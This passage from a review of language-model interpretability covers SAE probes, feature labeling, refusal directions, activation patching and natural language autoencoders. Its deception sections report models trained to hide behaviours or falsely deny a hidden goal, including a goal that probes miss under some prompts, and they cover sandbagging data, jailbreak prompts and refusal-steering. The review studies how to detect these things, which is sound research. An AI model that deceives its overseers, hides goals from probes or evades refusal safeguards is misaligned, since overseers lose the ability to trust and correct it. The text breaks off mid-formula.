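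Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for the word "short" contains s + h. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both at strength 1, which adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. If the second latent has the direction (s + h)/√2, it can reconstruct the sum alone at strength √2, which adds only about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favors the second version, in which the S latent does not activate on "short".

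Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but when one feature appeared only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

In Gemma 2 2B, the S latent had an F1 of 0.81 as a detector of words beginning with S. Compared with the S latent, the "short" latent had a direction only about a fifth as similar to that of an ordinary probe for S, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Deleting the "short" latent hurt the model's spelling because of this contribution. When Chanin and colleagues first subtracted the probe's direction from the latent, deleting what remained had no significant effect. The model therefore had and used the information that "short" begins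 with S, but that information was not in the S latent, which is the one a sparse probe would choose.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure is conservative because it counts a case only when the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

Raising k solves a different problem, feature splitting. One SAE had separate latents for words beginning with "l" and words beginning with "L", and a probe with two latents did much better than a probe with one. Absorption is harder to fix this way because the exceptions can be scattered over many latents for individual words.

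### A direction that predicts lies but barely changes them

Few probing studies test whether the model uses the information a probe reads. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) did so on a small scale in *The Geometry of Lies*, with an ordinary probe for lies in Llama-3.3-70B. The probe's AUC on held-out lies was 0.971. They then steered the model along the probe's direction in 27 role-play scenarios where the model had a reason to hide an unfavorable fact. The disclosure rate fell by 0.09 (95% interval from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.04), so steering may have had no effect.

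Steering along a different direction, the average difference between deceptive and honest role-play, cut disclosure from 0.48 to 0.20, which shows that steering can affect disclosure in these scenarios. The test used one steering strength and one answer per scenario, and a failure to steer doesn't prove that a direction is unused. But an AUC of 0.971 isn't enough to show that the model uses the direction.

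### Sparse probes against ordinary ones

If latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe limited to a few latents should have an advantage when data are scarce or misleading, because it can fit fewer accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another.

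"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes, mostly with 16 or 128 latents, against five standard methods, including logistic regression on the full activation. To test whether SAE probes improve on the other methods, it selected the method with the best validation score for each dataset and measured that method's test score, first with SAE probes among the options and then without them. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also brought no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples or with very unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did worse on average when some labels were wrong and when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

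A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. The label "living room" was plausible and adequate for English text, but the latent did not represent the concept across languages.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times before finding stronger baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability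 in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions that studies with positive results also differ in their classifiers, latents and baselines, so the way of combining tokens may not explain every disagreement.

### Detecting harmful intent

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe a similar test on a single safety problem. They trained probes to detect whether a user is asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. Some of the 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. Others contained harmful text in a harmless request, such as asking the model to count the words in the text.

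A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless requests that the probes had not seen. The team expected sparse probes to do best there, but the opposite happened:

- An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the changed ones.
- Probes with a single latent could not even fit the training data well.
- Probes with about 20 latents did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the changed ones.

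Further training of the SAE on chats closed only about half of the gap. The SAE had also lost relevant information, though a test on familiar prompts would barely have revealed this. When an ordinary probe read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the changed ones.

Smith and colleagues could not determine the cause. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The dictionary may also contain misleading patterns that are as easy to use as the right ones. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority, though it still expects SAEs to be useful for some purposes.

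### Finding concepts nobody had named

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that these negative results all concern concepts researchers had already chosen. When the concept is known, labeled examples are available to train an ordinary probe. SAEs may be more valuable for finding unknown concepts, such as an unsuspected bias in a model or a new predictor of a health outcome.

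In the DeepMind project, for example, the team inspected the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other differences in format before running the comparison, so the ordinary probe's excellent score is partly due to what the SAE revealed about the data.

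Kantamneni and colleagues show that SAEs aren't always necessary for such discoveries. They ran an ordinary probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens, and its strongest responses also pointed to punctuation. An SAE is still convenient because it provides many separate candidates with descriptions already attached. But each candidate is only a hypothesis and needs the same evidence about storage and use as any other latent.

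### Probes for deception and misuse in 2026

Most recent probes for deception read the full activation instead of a few latents, but many still fail when the kind of lie changes. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on one dataset at a time and found an average AUC of 0.983 on the same dataset but 0.732 on others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one fell to about 0.28 on other kinds, which means it usually ranked honest statements as more deceptive than lies.

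How much a probe's score drops depends on how the test data differs from the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on pairs with different instructions but identical model answers. Most of these probes scored above 0.95 on a new dataset built the same way. On role-play data, where the deception was in the answer itself, the best probe scored 0.706.

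When a probe fails on new data, the model's activations often still contain the information it needed. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios. It had an AUC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on those targets reached 0.936 and 0.869 using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play data. The role-play probe did nearly as well when it was limited to 8 to 15 of these components, chosen using labeled target examples. When a language model chose the components from descriptions, without target data, the role-play probe still improved on its original scores, reaching 0.881 and 0.662.

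Some lie detectors respond mainly to wording. Al Zami and colleagues built one from role-play in which the model denied knowing things it knew. It flagged 88% of false denials of knowledge, but also 95% of honest ones. When they compared only responses that read "I do not know the answer", it did no better than the best random directions. A direction built by contrasting answerable and unanswerable questions separated lies from honest uses of this sentence better than random directions on three of four models, though only narrowly on one. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested caught half of the lies on any model.

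Lies that a model learns in training may be harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to hide a behavior, such as inventing citations, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that the models knew about it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. A well-known probe from Apollo Research fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, close to chance. A probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the Apollo code set the probe's threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught in the original study from at least 96% to 73.2%.

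More varied training data appear to help a great deal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. About half contain falsehoods, mostly ones that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. The researchers then tested whether the probes could detect false denials of hidden goals, using seven kinds of model from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. These are among the best results so far. A much simpler method, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to admitting and denying a lie, did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

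Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers only. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers at a 2% false alarm rate. When the system prompt described a free user, the model denied the same goal, but the probe caught only 2% of these denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. If so, a probe used before deployment could miss a goal that becomes active only later.

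Probes that flag harmful requests have similar limits. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) finds that they take little compute and effectively detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests probes only on benchmarks absent from their training data, and finds that adding an instruction to classify the input consistently improves detection. It does not yet cover conversations with several turns or agents that use tools.

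## Explaining behavior by a single feature

A sparse probe starts with a concept and looks for latents that detect it. Researchers also start with a latent or neuron and ask what it is for. They often answer with a label such as "the deception feature", which implies both that the feature is active when a text involves deception and that it makes the model deceive. Either claim can be true without the other. A feature may be active whenever the model reads about fraud and yet have no influence on whether the model lies. Another may make the model lie when a researcher amplifies it, although it is normally active on texts unrelated to lying.

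### How researchers label a feature

Researchers usually have a language model label a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares two common versions of this method. One shows the language model the top five passages, with each token's activation value. The other shows it the top 20, with the active tokens marked.

The strongest examples are a small and unusual share of the inputs that activate a feature, so several labels can fit all of them. Suppose the email classifier's SAE has a latent that is active on 100 of 10,000 messages, namely every message that asks the reader to reset a password. Banks sent 40 of the 100, including the ten on which the latent is most active. All four labels below fit those ten:

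| Label | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a password reset | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Bank asks for a password reset | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 0.57 |
| Concerns account security | 100 | 0 | 400 | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Comes from a bank | 40 | 60 | 360 | 10% | 40% | 0.16 |

A hit is a message that the label covers and that activates the latent. A miss activates the latent, but the label doesn't cover it. With a false alarm, the label covers the message but the latent is inactive. Here the label predicts the latent, so precision is the share of covered messages that activate the latent, and recall is the share of activating messages that the label covers. (With sparse probes, the latent predicts the concept, so the two terms swap.)

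The second label is too narrow, the third is too broad, and the fourth is both. Someone who checked them only against the ten strongest examples would accept all three, because the messages they wrongly exclude activate the latent more weakly, and the messages they wrongly include don't activate it at all.

### One neuron with three meanings

The best-known warning about this method came from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They gave BERT about 625,000 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten from each source that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song meant. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Each set, seen alone, would have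 seemed to justify a different, confident label for the neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random or came from the top of a neuron's ranking. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. The difference between neurons and random sets therefore doesn't show that the neurons have meanings, since nobody had any reason to think the random directions stood for concepts. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

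Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes for this illusion, in which a direction has convincing top examples but no meaning of its own. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest out along any direction tend to be neighbors and resemble each other. Sentences from the four sources also occupy different regions of the activation space, so each source has its own group of neighbors farthest out along a direction. Finally, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

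Some of BERT's neurons had a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any one of four text sources, this held for 23–30% of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but it held in all four for only 1.9% of pairs. SAE latents, which are inactive on most tokens, may be easier to label than BERT's neurons, but a label for either needs testing on text from more than one source.

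### Scores that catch bad labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores to see which would detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. They began with a good label for a neuron and the list of inputs it covers. In the missing labels test, they dropped a random half of the list, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random inputs until the list was twice as long, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall both times. The table shows how often some of the scores did so on neurons from real vision and language models:

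| Score | Fell when the label was too narrow | Fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five scores passed both tests on real and simulated neurons: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms). Recall failed completely on broad labels. This failure matters most in practice, because showing people the strongest examples and asking whether the label fits them measures only recall.

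Most of the other failures happen because features are rarely active. In the email example, "comes from a bank" predicts whether the latent is active with 95.8% accuracy, while "never active" has 99% accuracy. Choosing half of the inputs for high activation, as several well-known studies have done, can also hide false alarms. If the other half is 25 random messages, it will contain on average only one of the 400 false alarms for "concerns account security".

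Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. Ordinary correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones. The researchers describe their two tests as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes both may still be unreliable in other ways.

These scores require a person or a model to judge whether the label covers each input, which is a lot of work for rare features. It takes less work to have a language model write new inputs from the label and check whether they activate the feature. That method favors narrow labels, because it never tests inputs that activate the feature but fall outside the label. In the email example, every message written from "bank asks for a password reset" would activate the latent.

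### Four measures instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine both approaches and add a test of the feature's effect on the model's output. Their first measure, clarity, uses texts that a language model writes from the label:

clarity = |2 × P(activation on a written text > activation on a random text) − 1|

It is 1 if the written texts always activate the feature more than random texts do, and 0 if they do so half of the time. Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing texts, comparing those that a language model judges to contain the concept with those that it judges not to. Purity uses the same judgments to check whether the strongest activations occur only on texts with the concept. Faithfulness, in a narrower sense than usual, measures whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept:

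faithfulness = (R_max − R_0) / (1 − R_0)

R_0 is the share of outputs that contain the concept when researchers set the feature to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any steering strength they try. If steering raises the share from 2% to 20%, faithfulness is 0.18.

A label can score well on some of these measures and badly on others. One feature responds to the idiom "under one's belt", but its label was "belt". Texts written from that label did not activate the feature much, so the label scored low on clarity, although it scored high on responsiveness and purity.

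For a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, Puri and colleagues' own labels averaged 0.57 for clarity, 0.78 for responsiveness and 0.69 for purity, but only about 0.2 for faithfulness. For the model's ordinary neurons, faithfulness was about 0.01. These faithfulness scores are low partly because the measure doesn't count a feature's suppression of a concept. Even so, a label that predicts when a feature is active usually predicts little about what happens when someone amplifies it.

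### Labels based on a feature's effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) labels features by their effects on the model's output. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for each token. This shows which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a label.

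One feature was active on sentences about business competition and made the model more likely to output words about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would reveal by itself.

To compare the two kinds of labels, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave a language model three sets of texts and asked which one matched the label. One set came from amplifying the labeled feature, and the other two came from amplifying random features. For SAE latents in Gemma 2, the model chose correctly 49.2% of the time with labels based on activating inputs and 56.5% with labels based on promoted tokens. Guessing would give 33%. Labels based on inputs were better at predicting what activates a feature, and combining both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. Puri and colleagues found the same trade-off. Labels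 based on promoted tokens had higher faithfulness than their own labels (0.29 compared with 0.21) but lower clarity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output-based labels to find inputs that activate "dead" latents, which previously had no known activating inputs.

A label can be more exact without being longer. Boggust and colleagues had a language model write labels in a small formal language, which has different notations for an exact string, all forms of a word, and a whole category. These labels scored about as well as those from two prose methods, and their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the prose labels. The notation also requires the model to specify either "the word *color*" or "any color", while "color terms" could mean either.

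### Latents that miss a paraphrase

Sometimes the label is reasonable but the latent itself is unreliable. Feature absorption is one cause, since a latent for a general concept can be inactive on particular examples of it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, identify another in TopK SAEs, which keep the k highest-scoring latents for each activation. They measured

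sensitivity = P(latent active on a paraphrase | latent active on the original)

In GPT-2, the most common latents nearly always stayed active, but for rare latents (those active on 0.5–5% of activations), average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so a researcher who chose k by reconstruction error would have ended up with the least reliable rare latents. The number of latents in the dictionary made little difference.

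The main cause is the cutoff, which leaves only the k highest-ranked latents active. With k at 128, a small change in wording can deactivate a latent by moving it from 127th to 129th. Raising k also moves the cutoff to a region where scores are closer together. Active latents nearest the cutoff dropped out on 94.1% of paraphrases, while those farthest above it dropped out on 0.6%. When Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps active latents ranked above their nearest competitors on a paraphrase, the sensitivity of rare latents rose by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction.

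Some latents detect a particular word, so a dropout is not an error when a paraphrase removes that word. But if a monitoring system relies on a rare latent to detect a topic, it misses the topic when that latent drops out. The strongest examples are unlikely to reveal this problem because their activations tend to be well above the cutoff.

### What it means for a feature to be a cause

The claim that a feature causes a behavior can mean at least four things:

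- The feature is sufficient if turning it on produces the behavior on inputs where it would not otherwise occur. Steering tests this.
- It is necessary if turning it off stops the behavior on inputs where it would otherwise occur. Ablation tests this.
- It is specific if changing it affects this behavior and little else, and if equally large changes to other features don't have the same effect. Steering and ablation test this only when researchers also measure other behaviors and try other features.
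- It is complete if nothing else contributes to the behavior within the stated range of inputs. Steering can't establish this. Ablation can refute it, by leaving some of the behavior in place. A more direct test holds the feature fixed and varies everything else to see whether the behavior still changes.

In the email classifier, cue A is sufficient for a yes, but it is necessary only on messages that contain A without B.

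Steering and ablation can both mislead. Steering can push an activation to values that no input produces, so it shows what a feature can do, not necessarily what it normally does. Ablation can miss a real cause if later components compensate, and it can exaggerate a minor one, as it did for the GPT-2 latents that were partly aligned with PC1.

### Refusal

Chat models are trained to refuse some requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues proposed a very simple explanation of this complex behavior. They argued that a single direction mediates refusal, since changing a model's activations along it changed whether the model refused.

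In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the single-direction account holds for 11 kinds of refusal. These include refusals of harmful requests, requests the model can't fulfill, questions that treat it as a person, questions with missing information, and harmless requests it should have answered. For each kind, they computed a direction by comparing average activations on the refused requests with average activations on harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. If all refusals shared one direction, the similarities would be close to 1.

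But steering along these directions had much the same effect. At the strengths reported for Gemma, each of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones, up from 50% of each in a deliberately balanced test set. Differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses nearly everything, but the balance between the two kinds of refusal was also similar at lower strengths. The one clear exception was Qwen 7B's direction for questions with missing information, which had almost no effect at the reported strength.

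Simple geometry shows how different directions can have the same effect. Suppose each refusal direction rᵢ is a mixture of a shared direction c and a part sᵢ that belongs to one kind of refusal, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another:

rᵢ = √0.5 · c + √0.5 · sᵢ

Any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Moving a distance α along any of them moves the activation 0.71α along c. If, in later layers, c determines whether the model refuses and the sᵢ parts affect only how the refusal is worded, then all the directions are equally good at producing refusals. Refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different steps can have the same effect on it. Equal effects from steering are therefore weak evidence that two directions represent the same thing.

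Joad and colleagues found two signs of such a mixture. First, the wording of refusals depended on the steering direction. For example, steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it is not human. Second, a small core of SAE latents was active across the different kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to one or a few kinds.

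The cosine similarities are weaker evidence for a shared core than they appear, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless requests. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless requests were unrelated and equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the harmless average would then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the shared harmless pool rather than from anything about refusal. Using a separate harmless set for each direction would help to show how much.

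The claim that one direction can control whether a model refuses has held up well, because steering along that direction is enough in most cases. But the steered model also refuses harmless requests, so it no longer distinguishes them from harmful ones. The claim is also incomplete if it means that the model represents every kind of refusal in the same way.

### Changing behavior through a dormant pathway

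Patching seems safer than steering, because it uses values that the model itself produced. Researchers run the model on two inputs and replace the part of one activation, x, that lies along a direction v with the corresponding part of the other, x′:

x_patched = x + (v·x′ − v·x) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that the unit vector v may not carry the relevant information even when the output changes as though the input had changed.

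Patching a direction works only if the direction differs between the two inputs and changing it can affect the output. A direction can have both properties because it is the sum of two unrelated parts that have one each. One part, called disconnected, differs between the inputs but has no effect on anything later. The other, called dormant, could affect the output but is normally the same for both inputs.

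They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. An input of x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third value, h₃, carries the signal. The first is disconnected and the second is dormant. The inputs 1 and 5 give hidden values (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and we patch from the second into the first along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference along v is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, the same as for input 5, although the patch never changed h₃. The difference along v came from the disconnected value, and the patch added part of it to the dormant value.

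Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", which the model should complete with "Ann". Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads pass along the order of the two names, and that the intermediate MLP in layer 8 contributes little. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. This one has 3,072 units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected.

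They then trained one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, so that patching along either would make the model behave as though the names were in the other order. The preference shift below is the percentage by which the model's log-odds preference for the correct name fell. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Preference shift | Predictions flipped |
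|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP has no such effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP learned. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

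The paper acknowledges that the MLP might instead contain two real signals about name order that normally cancel out, so that patching one direction reveals one of them. It describes this as unlikely because its argument would then imply that nearly every MLP along the way contains such a pair, while studies of particular tasks usually find that most components play little part.

### Is it an illusion?

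Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". Some of them had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train the directions. They argue that networks spread information over many units, and that there is no reason to expect the variation produced by inputs to avoid the disconnected dimensions. A direction with a large disconnected part may therefore reflect how the network represents something.

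A calculation on the copying network supports this. The one direction everyone accepts as correct there is (0, 0, 1), which picks out h₃. Subtracting its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

This calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, but both papers define patching with vectors of length 1. With the remainder rescaled to length 1, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is 5 again. The correct direction therefore passes, but so does the supposedly illusory one, because its connected part is the same vector once rescaled. The output of this network depends on only one combination of hidden values, so the test can't distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues note that their labels are artificial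 in this example, since rotating the axes swaps the two directions' roles. The copying network shows how a patch can work through a dormant part, but it doesn't show which directions in a real network are suspect.

Wu and colleagues make stronger objections to the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they consider a null result. They add that a preference shift can look large when little has changed. If a model's confidence in the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the shift is about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that the shift is informative even when the answer stays the same, because several components often share a task and three with this effect would together change the answer. Their argument is reasonable here because GPT-2 starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of the right name, so a shift of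 46.7% is substantial.

Makelov and colleagues also reported illusory directions for facts, such as one that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. With so little data, training can find a direction that merely produces one answer. This objection seems right, so the experiment with names is better evidence.

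The two papers agree about that experiment more than their titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated it, they flipped about 4% of predictions by patching the MLP and about 70% by patching the residual stream. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order, and Makelov and colleagues reached the same conclusion. They disagree about whether the MLP direction would have fooled anyone. It could have fooled a researcher who measured only the shift in preference, but not one who counted flipped answers.

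Whether "illusion" is the right word depends on the claim. Patching this direction can influence GPT-2's answer, so a claim limited to that is not an illusion. But the evidence favors Makelov and colleagues on whether GPT-2 normally uses this direction to pass on the order of the names. Patching the whole MLP has no such effect, the connected part of the direction barely differs between the two name orders, and a random MLP has a similar direction. Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part doesn't discredit a direction by itself, since the direction in the residual stream also has one but keeps most of its effect when that part is removed.

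## Summaries of activations in plain language

A feature label describes one latent or neuron and leaves out the rest of the activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a few paragraphs of English, which people can read without knowing about latents or directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. One explanation can contain a dozen separate claims, but they all share a single score in training.

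### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The verbalizer is a full copy. Researchers put an activation h into its prompt where a word would normally go and ask for an explanation. It outputs a text z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It takes z as input, and a learned linear map turns its final activation into an estimate of h, written ĥ(z).

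Plain copies can't do this because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word, so it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text before each cut, with instructions to imagine what a model reading it must be "thinking about". They trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the NLA typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

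The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each earns a reward:

r(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Training at this stage makes high-reward explanations more likely but doesn't check whether they are true. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better guesses from them. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from the summaries. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

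Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time. The explanations also referred to earlier lines of text that did not exist.

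### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also turns activations into text, but it answers a researcher's question about them, such as "What language is this text in?" Karvonen and colleagues trained the best-known oracles on about a million examples, each pairing activations with a desired answer, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026). The examples included questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of nearby words.

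Training an oracle requires examples whose answers researchers already know, so the oracle has to generalize when someone asks about a hidden goal. Training an NLA doesn't require known answers. An oracle's question can also act as a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, so if its explanation mentions that the user seems to be Russian, that is better evidence than an oracle's yes to "Is the user Russian?" However, researchers can't direct an NLA to the topic they care about.

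### Identifying an activation without describing it

The reward measures whether a text is enough to recover the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a text can be enough without being accurate. They imagine an explanation that makes two claims: the state is active on words like "sorry", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can locate the activation from the first claim, the second adds nothing to the score. Replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score little. They accept that the wording of a purpose can also change the reconstruction. But the reward then depends on how close the wording brings the reconstruction to the original activation, not on whether the purpose is right.

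Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge, which should favor the NLA. Given an activation, the reconstructor scored the verbalizer's explanation against explanations of activations from other conversations. The right explanation scored higher in all 320 comparisons. The reconstructor then scored it against copies in which another model had changed a single claim, for example from trademark law to copyright law. The original scored higher only 60.2% of the time, and the 95% interval, from 47% to 73%, includes chance.

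Changing one claim raised the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim raised it by 1.78 degrees, and using explanations of other activations raised it by about 24 degrees. The error was therefore more sensitive to an explanation's wording than to whether one of its claims was false.

### True information that earns no reward

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that, conversely, a true and informative explanation may receive no credit. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. It points right, and the explanation is "it is horizontal". This rules out half the possibilities but doesn't improve the best guess. A guess of "right" has a squared error of 0 if the activation points right and 4 if it points left,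 for an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

For guesses of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

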